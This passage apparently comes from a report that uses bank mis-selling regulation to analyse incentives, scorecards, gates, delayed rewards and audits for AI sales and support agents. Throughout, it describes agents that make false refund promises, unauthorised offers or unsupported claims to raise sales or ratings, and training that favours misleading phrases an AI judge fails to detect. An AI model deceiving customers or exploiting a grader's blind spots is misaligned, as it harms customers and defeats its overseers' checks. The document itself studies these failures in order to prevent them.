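An operator can easily delete a sales target from its agent's instructions, and the evidence that this helps is better than the evidence from banks. In the refund and investment experiments, misconduct was rare or absent in the control runs, where models had either no business aim or an achievable target. No bank could run such a clean comparison. An AI agent also has no manager who might keep pressing it to sell after the target is removed.

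But the people who run the agent have managers, and a product team that must raise sales can replace the deleted target with an instruction to meet more "customer needs". The operator can also hand the work to a vendor that it pays per sale, as Sedgwick feared banks would do with brokers. And if the vendor has trained the agent on sales or ratings, deleting a sentence from the instructions will not undo that training.

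The target can return even if nobody writes it down or trains on it, because the operator still has to choose between versions of the agent. Suppose an honest conversation leads to a sale 10% of the time and a misleading one 30% of the time. If version A misleads 1% of customers and version B misleads 5%, A will sell to 10.2% of customers and B to 11%. An operator who tries each version on 10,000 customers and keeps the one that sells more will choose B about 97% of the time, even though B's instructions contain no sales target and B may not be pursuing any goal that A isn't.

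Choosing agents by customer satisfaction has the same effect wherever false good news pleases customers. An operator that compared same-day satisfaction for the two agents in the 100-refund example would keep the one that made false promises.

Sales comparisons between vendors' agents raise the same problem. Tannenbaum cites another of his studies, a randomised trial on 100 websites, in which the specialised sales agent Javo increased sales among engaged visitors by 21.6% compared with a general-purpose model using the same tools. An operator cannot tell from that figure alone whether Javo gave better advice or applied more pressure. The trial also checked for unsupported product claims, returns, complaints and cancellations. An operator should want to see those results before choosing an agent on the sales figure, particularly given the tie between Tannenbaum's company and Javo.

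### Balanced scorecards

A balanced scorecard weights each measure and adds up the weighted results. The FCA described one firm that divided its bonus into four equal parts: what the employee sold; independent tests of sales quality; cancellations and complaints; and customer service, such as how quickly staff returned calls.

Imagine two sellers at such a firm, each with a score out of 100 on every part:

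| Measure | Pushy seller | Honest seller |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 50 |
| Sales quality | 60 | 90 |
| Complaints and cancellations | 85 | 90 |
| Customer service | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 81.25 | 77.5 |

The pushy seller scores higher overall, although sales make up only a quarter of the score. The pushy seller's 50-point lead in sales adds 12.5 points to the average, while the honest seller's leads of 30 and 5 points on other measures add only 8.75. If the other three measures keep equal weights, the honest seller scores higher only when the weight on sales is below about 19%. Raising that weight to a third, the most Sedgwick's limit allows, would widen the pushy seller's lead, with scores of 83.3 and 74.4.

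The stated weight can therefore be misleading. A measure affects the ranking only if people's scores on it differ, so customer service has no effect here because both sellers scored 80. Suppose sales scores across a team have a standard deviation of 20 points, the other three measures each have a standard deviation of 5, and the four are uncorrelated. With equal weights, sales accounts for 400 ÷ (400 + 25 + 25 + 25), or 84%, of the variance in total scores.

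Sedgwick also proposed a better test in 2021: sales should explain less than 33% of the variation in rewards within a role. In this example, the weight on sales would have to fall to about 9% to pass. An operator can run the same check on its agents by comparing how versions rank with and without the sales figure.

Many British schemes did not come close to balance even on paper. The FCA saw many "balanced" schemes in which more than half of the bonus came from sales. In Australia the stated weights fell considerably. This table shows the range of weights that banks gave to financial measures, after Sedgwick had reclassified some measures that were really about sales:

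| Role | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 0–45% | 0–30% |
| General sellers | 8–100% | 0–35% |
| Home lenders | 10–85% | 13–35% |
| Managers | 0–100% | 13–35% |

The 2021 range for home lenders leaves out one scorecard with a weight of 80%, which the bank was reviewing.

The reclassification was needed because some banks had put sales under other headings. For example, they treated referrals as productivity or customer measures, but counted a referral as successful only if it led to a sale. Other scorecards included "needs met", which also required a sale. Moving such items to the financial column raised its weight above the recommended third on some scorecards, though usually not by much. In other cases Sedgwick could not work out the true weight because the bank had grouped these items with genuine customer measures.

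By 2021 most Australian banks also let managers use their judgement to decide ratings and bonuses. Sedgwick thought this made schemes harder to game, and the £510 sale shows why. A seller who cannot calculate what one more sale is worth has less reason to force it through. But the weights then have little effect unless managers follow them when they rate staff. The FCA warned that managers used to judging people by their sales may keep favouring the best sellers even when the scheme has no formal link to sales.

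Judgement offers less protection when a developer trains an AI agent. Even if an AI judge gives each conversation an overall grade without stated weights, training will reinforce whatever raises the grade, because the agent can learn from the results without knowing the formula.

Team bonuses do not carry over well to AI agents either. In a branch of 20 people who share a bonus equally, a banker who pushes through an unsuitable sale gets only a twentieth of the reward. Copies of an AI agent may handle thousands of conversations, but they all run on the same model. If the model learns a misleading habit in training that increases sales, the habit raises the result in every conversation where it appears, so pooling the results does not weaken the incentive.

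Scoring several things at once is still useful for AI agents, but the way the measures combine matters as much as their weights. T-Tech trained its support agent on the score *p*(0.3 + 0.7*c*), where *p* stands for supported claims and *c* for coverage. A full but unreliable reply might have *p* = 0.4 and *c* = 1, and a reliable but incomplete one *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.4. A simple average scores the unreliable reply higher (0.70 against 0.65), but T-Tech's formula scores it lower (0.40 against about 0.52). Because the formula multiplies by *p*, an agent cannot fully make up for unsupported claims with greater coverage.

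### Quality gates

A quality gate is stricter, because no amount of selling can make up for failing it. If the firm in the example requires a score of 80 on sales quality, the pushy seller, with 60, receives nothing, and the honest seller keeps 77.5.

However, a gate does not reward quality above the minimum. If the pushy seller can raise quality to exactly 80 without losing any sales, the average becomes 86.25 and the pushy seller is ahead again. Customers are better off, but the firm still pays more for sales than for further care. The funding rule at Wells Fargo was a gate of this kind, and some bankers met it with fake deposits.

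Gates and similar deductions became common in Britain. At the firms that answered the online assessment, more than two-thirds of schemes stopped or reduced bonuses when sales quality fell short, and firms had recently strengthened these penalties in more than a third of schemes. The FCA described one firm that paid half of its incentives for customer satisfaction, regardless of sales. The other half was for sales, paid once a year and subject to a gate based on quality tests. The FCA cautioned that such measures have to be strict enough to deter mis-selling.

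Some firms disadvantaged honest staff by requiring employees to reach a sales target before they could earn anything from their scorecard. If the firm in the example required a sales score of 60, the honest seller would earn nothing for scoring 90 on both quality and complaints.

Sedgwick found that Australian banks were evenly split between gates and what he called modifiers, which reduce a bonus according to how serious a breach was. A moderate breach typically cost at least 20% of the bonus, and a severe one cost all of it. In the example, a 20% cut would be enough, since it would take the pushy seller from 81.25 to 65.

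Most of these gates relied on formal findings, such as a warning or a breach of the bank's code of conduct, so they affected only people who had been caught. At Wells Fargo, such a gate would have made almost no difference to bankers who simulated funding, because the bank investigated so few of them. A gate based on regular tests of everyone's work is much stronger. But neither the FCA nor Sedgwick compared mis-selling at firms with and without gates, so the case for gates rests mainly on how they change incentives.

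### A weighted penalty or a hard limit

For an AI agent, the choice between a scorecard and a gate becomes a choice between a penalty for misleading customers and a limit that the agent may not cross. Tannenbaum proposes an objective for sales agents that uses both. The agent should maximise

expected qualified progress − *λ* × expected action misrepresentation

while product fit and support for its claims stay above set minimums and harm to consumers stays below a set maximum. Qualified progress means a step towards a purchase that suits the customer and that the agent has the authority to take. Action misrepresentation includes offering to do something the agent cannot do, such as ship a cable without a shipping tool. The number *λ* sets how much progress the agent must give up for each misrepresentation. Telling a customer that none of the company's plans meets their needs would often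 be the correct result. Tannenbaum presents this as a design proposal and has not tested it.

Suppose an operator scores a reply by the chance that the customer goes ahead with the purchase. A truthful explanation of how to order the cable leads 40% of customers to buy it, and a false offer to ship it leads 60% to go ahead. A second program checks for false offers. When it finds one, it can apply a penalty by subtracting 0.3 from the score, or a limit by giving the reply no reward.

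| Check on false offers | Truthful reply | False offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Penalty of 0.3, all caught | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Penalty of 0.3, half caught | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gate, half caught | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gate, a quarter caught | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The penalty works when the check catches every false offer, but fails when it misses half of them. The gate still works when half are missed, because the agent loses the whole reward each time the check catches a false offer. The gate fails once the check catches fewer than a third. A large enough penalty would work as well as the gate, but to set it, the operator would have to know how much a false offer is worth and how often the check misses one.

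In training experiments by Wei and colleagues, a penalty combined with a list in the instructions cut the models' use of prohibited strategies by more than half but did not eliminate it. A gate that relied on the same judge would have the same weakness, because training would favour misleading phrases that the judge fails to detect.

Limits are most reliable when ordinary software can enforce them. In the compensation experiment by Ma and colleagues, a payment system that added up earlier payments and refused any new one that would take the total over the $40 cap would have made the overspending impossible, whatever the agents were trying to achieve. Such a limit acts before the money moves, whereas a bank's gate takes away a bonus after the customer has been misled.

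Limiting what an agent says is harder, because a program first has to recognise a false promise or an unsuitable product. In one of Tannenbaum's cases, a customer needed a confidential, soundproof room for therapy, and the only product available was a shared desk with access to meeting rooms. The agent admitted that this did not fit but still discussed signing up for it while the customer waited for a private office. A limit on product fit should rule out that suggestion, but a check only for honest product descriptions might let it through.

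The operator must also decide whether a limit applies to every reply or only on average. If an agent's sources have to support 95% of its claims on average, it can still make one unsupported claim in 20, and training may concentrate those claims where they increase sales most. The agent would still meet the limit if customers considering the most expensive product heard most of the unsupported claims.

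An operator that uses a weighted penalty in training should still state the rule in the agent's instructions without mentioning a penalty for breaking it. Okamoto and colleagues found that some models obeyed a rule less often when their instructions mentioned the fine and the low odds of an audit.

A gate can also help stop a removed target from returning when the operator chooses between versions. The operator first rejects every version that misleads too many customers, then compares the rest on sales or satisfaction. With a limit of 2%, version B from the earlier example should be rejected before anyone sees its sales.

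This works only if the operator checks enough conversations. Suppose reviewers read 100 conversations from each version, recognise every misleading one, and reject a version if they find more than two. A version that misleads 5% of customers will pass about 12% of the time. If the operator tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%, and the sales comparison may then pick it. Reading 1,000 conversations from each version, with a limit of 20 misleading ones, would make it very unlikely that any of them pass.

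## Measuring what happens after the conversation

A false promise can look fine in a transcript and earn a good rating, but the customer often discovers it later, when the refund fails to arrive or an insurer rejects a claim. An employer can therefore wait before deciding what a sale was worth.

### Deferral and clawback

Under deferral, a firm calculates a seller's bonus every month or quarter but pays part of it later, and only if the sales turn out well. Under clawback, the firm pays the bonus straight away and takes some back if a sale goes wrong. The FSA suggested linking deferred pay to cancellation rates, complaints and ongoing checks on sales quality. Some firms count only upheld complaints, meaning those found to be justified.

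Under a typical clawback, the amount a seller must repay shrinks over time. In an example from the FCA's *Intermediated distribution, remuneration and consumer outcomes* (2026), a seller earns £400 commission on an insurance policy with a four-year clawback. If the customer cancels after one year, the seller repays £300.

This makes a bad sale less profitable without making it a loss. Suppose half the customers who buy an unsuitable policy cancel after a year and the other half never do. The seller still earns an average of £400 − ½ × £300 = £250 per unsuitable sale, and nothing for telling a customer not to buy. To remove the incentive to make these sales, the firm would have to take back more than it paid, or investigate the seller's work when customers cancel.

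One firm could not satisfy the FSA that it monitored clawbacks of sales bonuses effectively or knew why customers were cancelling. One of its sellers kept a bonus of £40,000 after the firm clawed back £19,000, about a third of the original sum, and several colleagues also had high clawbacks. The cancellations were probably the firm's best evidence about the seller's honesty, but it used them only to adjust the bonus. The FSA also criticised firms that sold insurance without reviewing rejected claims for each member of staff. A cluster of rejections may mean that someone has been glossing over the exclusions.

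### What sellers do when the clawback ends

There is little research on whether deferral or clawback makes front-line sellers more honest. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) is a theoretical paper about bank managers who control risk. In its model, a moderate deferral rule reliably improves the manager's effort only if the manager has good enough alternatives to the job, and a stringent rule backfires. In the car dealership trial, some staff received bonuses in advance and had to return money if they missed targets, but not if they made bad sales.

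Life insurance provides better evidence, because the clawback on each policy ends on a known date. New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority collected data from 12 insurers on policies active between April 2011 and March 2015. Its report, *Factors influencing insurance policy survival* (2016), found that customers were 1.6 to 2.2 times as likely to cancel or stop paying for a policy outside the clawback period as for one inside it, depending on how the insurer paid commission. Clawback made no difference where the insurer had paid no commission, which suggests that sellers' pay explains the pattern better than customers' changing needs do.

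The data are incomplete because the regulator could link only about 41% of policies to an adviser, and insurers often had not recorded why a policy ended. The regulator's public account, the FMA's *Replacing life insurance* (2016), says that product quality played only a minor part in whether customers replaced a policy. It also says that some advisers charged the clawback to the customer, who then had a reason to keep a bad policy.

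The FCA found a smaller effect in Britain. Lapse rates rose by about two percentage points after both two-year and four-year clawback periods ended. Some of this rise may come from customers renewing a mortgage, since fixed-rate deals typically last two to five years. The FCA estimated that at most 16,000 to 19,000 customers, about 0.2% of its sample, might have suffered from needless switching, and concluded that insurers' controls generally work.

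Both studies suggest that some sellers wait for the clawback to expire before they replace a policy, but neither measured whether the original sale was honest.

Clawback can even cause bad sales. An insurance industry group told the FCA that some sellers who owe clawback sell new policies to cover the debt. Those policies lapse more often, so the debt grows until the seller leaves the market. The group's members wrote off about £100 million between 2019 and July 2025, much of it owed by firms that sell by phone without giving advice. In Mortgage Solutions' *Protection policy churn is costing firms and insurers must act* (2026), an executive at the British firm LSL said some firms depend on replacing policies as a "means to stay ahead of the clawback". A small AI vendor that has to repay its fee whenever a customer reopens a case could end up in the same position.

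### Rewarding an agent late

An operator can judge its AI agent by returned goods, cancelled contracts, repeat contacts, decisions that staff later reverse, and complaints. It can use these outcomes to train the agent, choose between versions, or decide when to withdraw one.

Clawback affects sellers partly because they anticipate it, so they may turn down a doubtful sale before any customer has cancelled. An agent cannot improve through training until the outcomes have arrived and the developer has used them. But the developer can hold back the agent's entire reward until the outcome is known. Few employers could do the same to a seller, who needs a regular income.

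Liang and colleagues trained one version of a shopping adviser on ratings given on the spot and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, then tested both with 200 people. Each participant used one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after an outcome |
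|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

An operator that looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer either version.

Training used simulated outcomes, so nobody had to wait for the results of real purchases. This can work even if the simulation is inaccurate. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the agent can raise that expectation with a false claim. A second model that simulates the purchase without seeing the conversation will make mistakes, but the agent's claims cannot influence those mistakes.

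It is fairly easy to predict whether a television will suit a buyer, since the screen either has the required resolution or it doesn't, but much harder to predict whether a loan will suit them in three years. The participants who bought nothing also received no new information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a suitable product would not have lost points.

### Selling in the Wild

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) followed real purchases through to returns and complaints. In this trial, the sales agent Javo outsold a general-purpose model by 21.6% among visitors who chatted. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of AISO Boost, which operates Javo. He does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed, although an appendix mentions a "registered plan". Many of the websites came from his own network of clients and agencies.

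The trial ran from 1 May to 30 September 2026 on 100 websites, most of them shops, hotels and holiday rentals. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo, or an agent based on GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's own human chat staff instead. The two AI agents had the same chat window, product data and tools, and the same filter checked their prices, discounts and policy statements. Both identified themselves to visitors as AI.

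Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, with a plausible range of 5.1% to 14.9%. It sold to 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with it, while human staff sold to 11.20%. Satisfaction was almost identical, at 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for human staff, but a conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

Tannenbaum also set guardrail measures, which must not get worse while sales improve. The last three rows of the table come from a sample of messages that human auditors checked.

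| Guardrail measure | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% with no agent |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% with no agent |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 with no agent |
| Messages with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% with GPT-5.2 |
| Messages with a prohibited pressure tactic | 0.01% | 0.05% with GPT-5.2 |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | 3 with GPT-5.2 |

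These results are good, and they agree with an earlier experiment that Tannenbaum cites, in which a chatbot on a large retail platform raised sales by 16.3% without increasing returns. But the table gives returns only for Javo and for the condition without an agent, so it doesn't show whether the extra purchases made with Javo, compared with GPT-5.2, were more likely to be returned.

The return rate also seems to cover every order in each group. Only 8% of visitors chatted, though on the trial's planning figures they would place roughly a third of the orders. Tannenbaum's rule allowed the overall return rate to rise by up to half a percentage point. The return rate among customers who chatted could therefore have risen by about 1.5 points, from around 4% to 5.5%, without breaking this rule.

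Unsupported claims in 0.15% of messages can still reach many people. If Javo sends four messages in a typical conversation, about 0.6% of conversations contain such a claim, or roughly 2,700 of the 452,000 it held during the trial.

Javo's low figures are more surprising given its training. The developers taught it to prefer messages that came just before progress towards a sale, such as a booking, over those that came before the customer stalled or left. Immediate rewards of this kind made other agents less honest. The developers also trained Javo on 34,000 examples of keeping to a site's policies and product data, and these seem to have mattered a great deal. A version trained without them scored slightly higher at selling to simulated customers, with 7.13 out of 10 against 7.01 for the full version. On a separate test of handling retail tasks within a store's policy, it succeeded 58% of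 the time, compared with 73% for the full version and 65% for the model Javo was built on.

The trial provides little evidence about the products on which mis-selling has stayed hidden longest, because the agents on the three financial advice sites could explain services and book consultations but could not recommend a product. Follow-up was also short, as Tannenbaum counted refunds and cancellations only until 30 October. A customer who booked a villa in September for the following summer had plenty of time to cancel after the count ended. The paper also came out in October, so it may not include the last refunds.

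### The cost of waiting

Javo held about 2,950 conversations a day. If customers have 30 days to return what they buy, it will have held nearly 90,000 conversations before anyone knows how many of the first day's purchases were returned. A human seller with 20 conversations a day would have held 600. The version of Javo in the trial was six months old by the time the refund window closed. Vendors replace their models so often that an agent would usually be retired before a four-year clawback period ended.

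An operator can limit the damage by giving a new version to 1% of customers first, as Nubank did with its card-delivery agent, but it then has to wait longer to learn how the version performs. Suppose the old version has a return rate of 4%, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5% under the new one. It needs about 3,200 orders from the new version. If one conversation in nine leads to an order, Javo would collect that many in ten days by giving the new version all of its traffic, in 14 weeks with 10%, and in more than two and a half years with 1%.

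Small releases are therefore good for catching gross errors that show up quickly, but nearly useless for catching slow, moderate ones. Tannenbaum's trial had separate rules for quick errors, which allowed an agent to be paused at a site if weekly monitoring found that more than 0.1% of conversations contained an unauthorised offer, that complaints had risen above three times their earlier level, or that one incident threatened serious harm. Unauthorised discounts led to pauses at two sites, for five site-days in total. For slower errors, the operator has to widen the release in steps and accept that some customers will be harmed before the figures are clear.

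Once an outcome is known, someone still has to work out whether it resulted from what the agent said. A customer may return a sofa because the agent misstated its width, or because the colour looked wrong at home. In the data used to train Javo, only 17.4% of the 4.6 million conversations had a known outcome, and a typical conversation had ten turns, any of which might have caused the outcome.

Operators avoid most of this difficulty when they are only choosing between versions of an agent. If an operator assigns customers to two versions at random and one version's customers return far more goods, that version is very probably the cause, even if the operator can't tell which reply was responsible. Training an agent requires judging individual messages, because rewarding every message in a successful conversation also rewards any false ones the customer didn't notice.

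### Customers the figures miss

Some customers never discover the harm. People who don't know what is wrong with their insurance policy are satisfied and keep it, which produces the same combination of low lapse rates and high satisfaction that the FCA considers a likely sign of suitable products. In New Zealand, insurers accepted 28,000 life insurance claims in four years, compared with about a million active policies. That is fewer than one accepted claim per hundred policies a year, so very few customers find out in any given year whether their policy will pay.

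Telling customers about the problem may not produce many cancellations either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book and could keep it or take a cash bonus. After the researchers explained the persuasion, the share who kept the book fell by only one to five percentage points across versions of the experiment. Many may have liked the book, while others may have been too embarrassed or indifferent to change their minds, and the return rate can't be used to tell these groups apart.

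To find harm of this kind, the operator has to search its own records without waiting for the customer to report it. If an agent says that a refund is on its way, a program can check whether the company sent one. To find wrongful refusals, staff can decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the agent's answers.

Customers who give up are harder to detect, because they don't come back and so lower the number of repeat contacts. Suppose agent A fails to solve 20 cases in 100, and all 20 customers come back. Agent B fails to solve 30, but half of those customers give up because it is so tiresome to deal with. Agent B looks better because it has only 15 repeat contacts. Similarly, an agent that both sells subscriptions and handles cancellations can lower its cancellation rate by making it hard to leave. The operator should count all attempts to cancel and all requests for a person,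 including unsuccessful ones. Tannenbaum's auditors looked for visitors who asked for a human and were not offered one, but his table of guardrails doesn't include a figure for them.

The last difficulty is that some customers complain about honest refusals. In the example with 100 refund requests, suppose 10 of the 40 customers refused by the honest agent complain, and 10 of the dishonest agent's customers complain when their money doesn't arrive. Both agents receive 10 complaints, but counting only upheld complaints gives the honest agent 0 and the dishonest agent 10.

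Reversed decisions need the same care. The customer with the 45-day-old coat might follow the honest agent's suggestion, ask staff for an exception and get the refund. The record will then show that staff overturned the agent's decision, even though the decision was correct. The operator has to note whether staff corrected a mistake or made an exception, and whoever decides this should not have a bonus that depends on the agent's score.

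## Mystery shopping, call-backs and transcript checks

Returns and complaints can take months to arrive, and customers who never notice the harm do not complain. Auditing conversations can catch a false promise much sooner. The British firms the FSA reviewed relied heavily on routine checks of their sales, but few that sold face to face had worked out how to check what their staff said to customers.

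### What routine checks missed

One common check was to read the sales file, in which the seller records the customer's circumstances and the reasons for the sale. Suppose an adviser tells a borrower that the lender is more likely to approve her application if she also buys insurance. The file will contain her income, her signature and a sensible reason for the cover, but not the remark that persuaded her. The FSA thought reviews of written records were unlikely to catch this kind of behaviour.

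Some reviewers also worked from narrow checklists, which gave a minor administrative error the same weight as a mistake likely to cost the customer money. Others checked whether the sale had followed the firm's guidelines but did not look for customers who had ended up worse off.

Calls to customers after the sale could have shown what sellers had told them, but one firm mostly used the calls to ask about satisfaction. Its callers asked yes/no questions, such as whether the seller had explained the product's limitations. A customer who was told about two of five exclusions will answer yes, because she does not know about the other three.

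Some firms had an assessor sit in on sales conversations as part of staff training. The FSA accepted that this can show whether a seller is competent, but a seller who knows an assessor is listening is unlikely to mislead the customer. In its 2014 follow-up, the FCA found firms still relying on observation and objected that staff "can alter their conduct accordingly".

### What the regulators recommended

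The FSA wanted firms to test what customers had heard and how they fared. One way is mystery shopping, an audit in which a tester poses as an ordinary customer. At one firm, testers recorded sound and video of each visit, and independent staff reviewed the recordings for sales pressure and false information. The staff also checked what the seller later wrote in the file against what the tester had said.

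Call-backs work better with open questions. "When would this policy pay out?" reveals more than "Did the adviser explain when the policy pays out?", because a customer who answers "whenever I'm off work" has probably not heard about the exclusions. The FCA described a firm that adopted this method after it realised its file reviews could not detect pressure selling. Staff from outside the sales team made the calls.

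Firms can also record conversations, which is easy by phone and harder in a branch. If a firm could not effectively control the risks of a large bonus in face-to-face sales, the FSA expected it to make the incentive scheme less risky.

Both regulators wanted extra checks on the people most likely to mislead, such as top sellers and anyone whose sales jumped near a target. One firm raised the bonus of staff who reached a quarterly target. Its managers listed everyone who had just reached or just missed the target, compared each person's sales in the preceding weeks with other times, and looked more closely at anything suspicious. It made sense to include those who had just missed it because they had faced the same temptation. Another firm paid a higher rate beyond a target and aimed some of its call-backs at staff whose sales had risen sharply once that rate applied.

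An operator can use the same approach on an AI agent, but an agent without access to its sales count will not produce a spike near a target. The operator should instead look for a jump in sales after someone edits the agent's instructions or installs a new version, and read more of the conversations from that period.

In 2014, many firms still did not actively test sales conversations with checks like these, and those that did often failed to look for pressure selling. The smallest firms tended to rely on measures such as cancellation rates, which depend on customers spotting the problem themselves.

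### What mystery shoppers found in banks

Mystery shopping can uncover widespread misconduct that paperwork hides. For *Financial (Dis-)Information*, Giné and Mazer sent trained auditors to financial institutions in Ghana, Mexico and Peru to ask for a loan or a savings account. They recruited local residents to pose as borrowers, because lenders often visited applicants at home. Each auditor followed a randomly assigned script that determined how experienced the customer seemed, how much he wanted to borrow, and whether a competitor had offered him better terms.

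The researchers then worked out how much of each product's total cost the staff had disclosed:

| Source of the information | Share of an everyday account's cost | Share of a loan's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, without a prompt | 29% | 18% |
| Printed materials | 35% | 20% |

The information staff volunteered did not correlate with the product's actual cost, so customers could not use it to compare banks. Mexican law requires banks to offer a basic account without the usual fees. Auditors asked for an everyday account in 54 visits, and staff offered the basic account in two of those visits.

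Staff behaved much the same in all three countries, although the rules differed greatly. An international index of consumer protection in finance ranked Peru second and Ghana second from bottom. An inspector who read only the regulations, or the signed forms, would probably have expected Peruvian customers to hear much more about costs. Lenders did cut the amount they approved when an auditor asked to borrow a large share of the household's income, which protected customers from debt but also the lenders' own money.

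The study detected poor service but didn't test a way to improve it. Its lesson for choosing testers is clearer in a related paper on Mexico alone, *Financial (dis-)information*. Gine, Martinez Cuellar and Mazer found that staff said especially little about avoidable fees to auditors who seemed to know little about the market. The Indian insurance agents also gave somewhat better advice to knowledgeable customers. An audit by testers who sound like experts will therefore make a service look better than it is for the people who most need honest advice.

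AI agents are easier to test for this fault than bank staff. A clerk would get suspicious if two people told nearly the same story, so researchers have to spread their scripts over many clerks and compare averages. An agent that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier testers. An operator can send it the same complaint about a broken kettle a thousand times, mentioning the customer's legal right to a refund in half of them and just asking what the customer can do in the other half. If the agent offers refunds to the first group and repairs to the second, it is exploiting customers who don't know their rights.

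### Whether audits improve behaviour

The FSA wrote that such monitoring can also deter misconduct, and that recorded calls had done so at one firm, but it did not publish a measurement. The most relevant experiment comes from Ghana, where small shopkeepers take in and pay out cash for customers' mobile money accounts. The phone companies and their partner banks set the fees, and the shopkeepers may not change them, but they overcharged on more than 22% of transactions.

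Annan (2023), in *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, randomly assigned 130 local markets to four groups. Customers in the first group learned the official fees, those in the second received a free phone number for reporting suspected cheating, those in the third got both, and those in the control group got neither. The researchers told the vendor in every treated market what the customers had received. Auditors then made real transactions and compared what they paid with the official fee.

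Overcharging fell by 21 percentage points, or 72%, and the programme that combined fees and phone number worked best. Vendors in the treated markets who were not part of the programme also cheated less. Treated vendors' total sales rose by 52%, apparently because customers trusted them more and increased their use of the service. This result should encourage managers who fear, as some did at Wells Fargo, that strict checks will reduce sales.

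But the audits only measured misconduct in this experiment. Vendors changed their behaviour because customers could now recognise and report an overcharge, so the experiment does not show that mystery shopping deters anyone. The same caution applies to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services*, which describes a trial in rural Ghana that also used mystery shoppers. Misconduct halved there because new vendors arrived. More competition had made New York's garages less honest because their customers wanted a false result, whereas misconduct in Ghana harmed the customers.

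A trial registered as *Competition for Transparency* makes the audit part of the treatment. Mobile money agents can win a monthly prize draw only if random mystery shopping visits confirm that they are eligible. This design would not isolate the effect of the visits, because the agents also know about the prize and know that customers are watching them.

Mystery shopping therefore plausibly deters bad behaviour in people, but the effect is not well measured. For an AI agent, deterrence is doubtful in principle. A vendor who hears about an audit can worry and behave better before any auditor arrives. An agent that keeps no memory between conversations can respond this way only if someone mentions the audit in its instructions, and Okamoto and colleagues found that mentioning that audits are rare can backfire. Recording calls may also restrain a salesperson even if nobody plays them back, but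 transcripts don't affect an agent unless someone reads them. Audits of an agent help mainly when the operator uses the results to change its instructions, retrain it or withdraw it.

### How many conversations to check

Suppose an agent misleads one customer in 200. If a reviewer reads *n* conversations chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is misleading is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

This is 22% for 50 conversations and more than 99% for 1,000. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every misleading conversation. If he recognises only a share *r* of them, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − *r*/200)ⁿ:

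| Conversations checked | Reviewer recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 12% | 2% |
| 200 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 92% | 39% |

A reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations and recognises a tenth of the misleading ones will find about as many as one who reads 200 and recognises half. Improving recognition often costs less than reading more conversations. Giving reviewers access to payment records, for example, lets them check whether "your refund is on its way" is true, which they can't tell from the words alone.

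A clean result from a small sample means little. If an agent misled almost 6% of its customers, a perfect reviewer who read 50 conversations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding nothing wrong.

Targeted checks find more problems for the same effort. Suppose 50 of a month's 10,000 conversations are misleading, and 40 of those 50 are among the 1,000 that followed a change in the agent's instructions. Fifty random checks within that group have an 87% chance of finding at least one misleading conversation, compared with 22% for 50 random checks across the whole month. The operator still needs a random sample, because a targeted sample gives no estimate of the overall rate and the operator may have guessed wrong about where to look.

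Random sampling is weakest when an agent behaves badly only with a certain kind of customer, as in the therapy-like experiment by Williams and colleagues. An operator can guard against this by separately sampling customers who seem confused, agree very quickly, or say they are short of money.

### Reading every transcript

Operators of AI agents have a large advantage over the firms the FSA reviewed because they can keep a complete, searchable transcript of every conversation. The transcript includes everything the agent told the customer, whereas a seller's file is his own summary. Operators can also choose which conversations to read without revealing the choice to the agent.

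Transcript checks can cover millions of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, more than any team of people could have read in a reasonable time. The transcripts came from tests and training, not customer conversations, but an operator could search for false refund promises in a similar way.

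The same investigation also shows how a large search can fail. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth because the search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a whole set. An operator could make this mistake if, for example, one of its vendors stores phone conversations separately from chats. Before relying on a search, the operator should compare the number of transcripts searched with the number of conversations held.

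### How AI graders go wrong

No operator can pay people to read every transcript, so the first reader will usually be another AI model. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on a narrow task, rating on a five-level scale how likely the customer was to buy by the end of a sales conversation. GPT-4o, now an old model, was right in about 69% of conversations. With ten worked examples in its instructions, it reached 78% in Chinese and 82% in English. A far smaller model, which the researchers trained on 19,178 real, expert-labelled marketing conversations, reached about 93%.

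Su and colleagues combined the small model's judgement with an AI judge's score for selling skill, and the combined score correlated with human ratings at 0.86. A grading system can thus rank agents well and still misjudge many individual conversations. Such a system is adequate for choosing between two versions of an agent, but not for deciding whether a particular customer is owed an apology.

Current models are probably better graders than GPT-4o, but honesty is harder to grade than interest in buying. A customer's own messages usually reveal whether he wants the product, so Su and colleagues had their AI judge give credit only for progress visible in those messages. This kept an agent from earning a high score just by claiming success. The same check would not catch dishonesty, because the customer who believed the promise about the coat will sound delighted. To grade honesty, the grader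 needs the policy, the payment records and the list of tools the agent can use.

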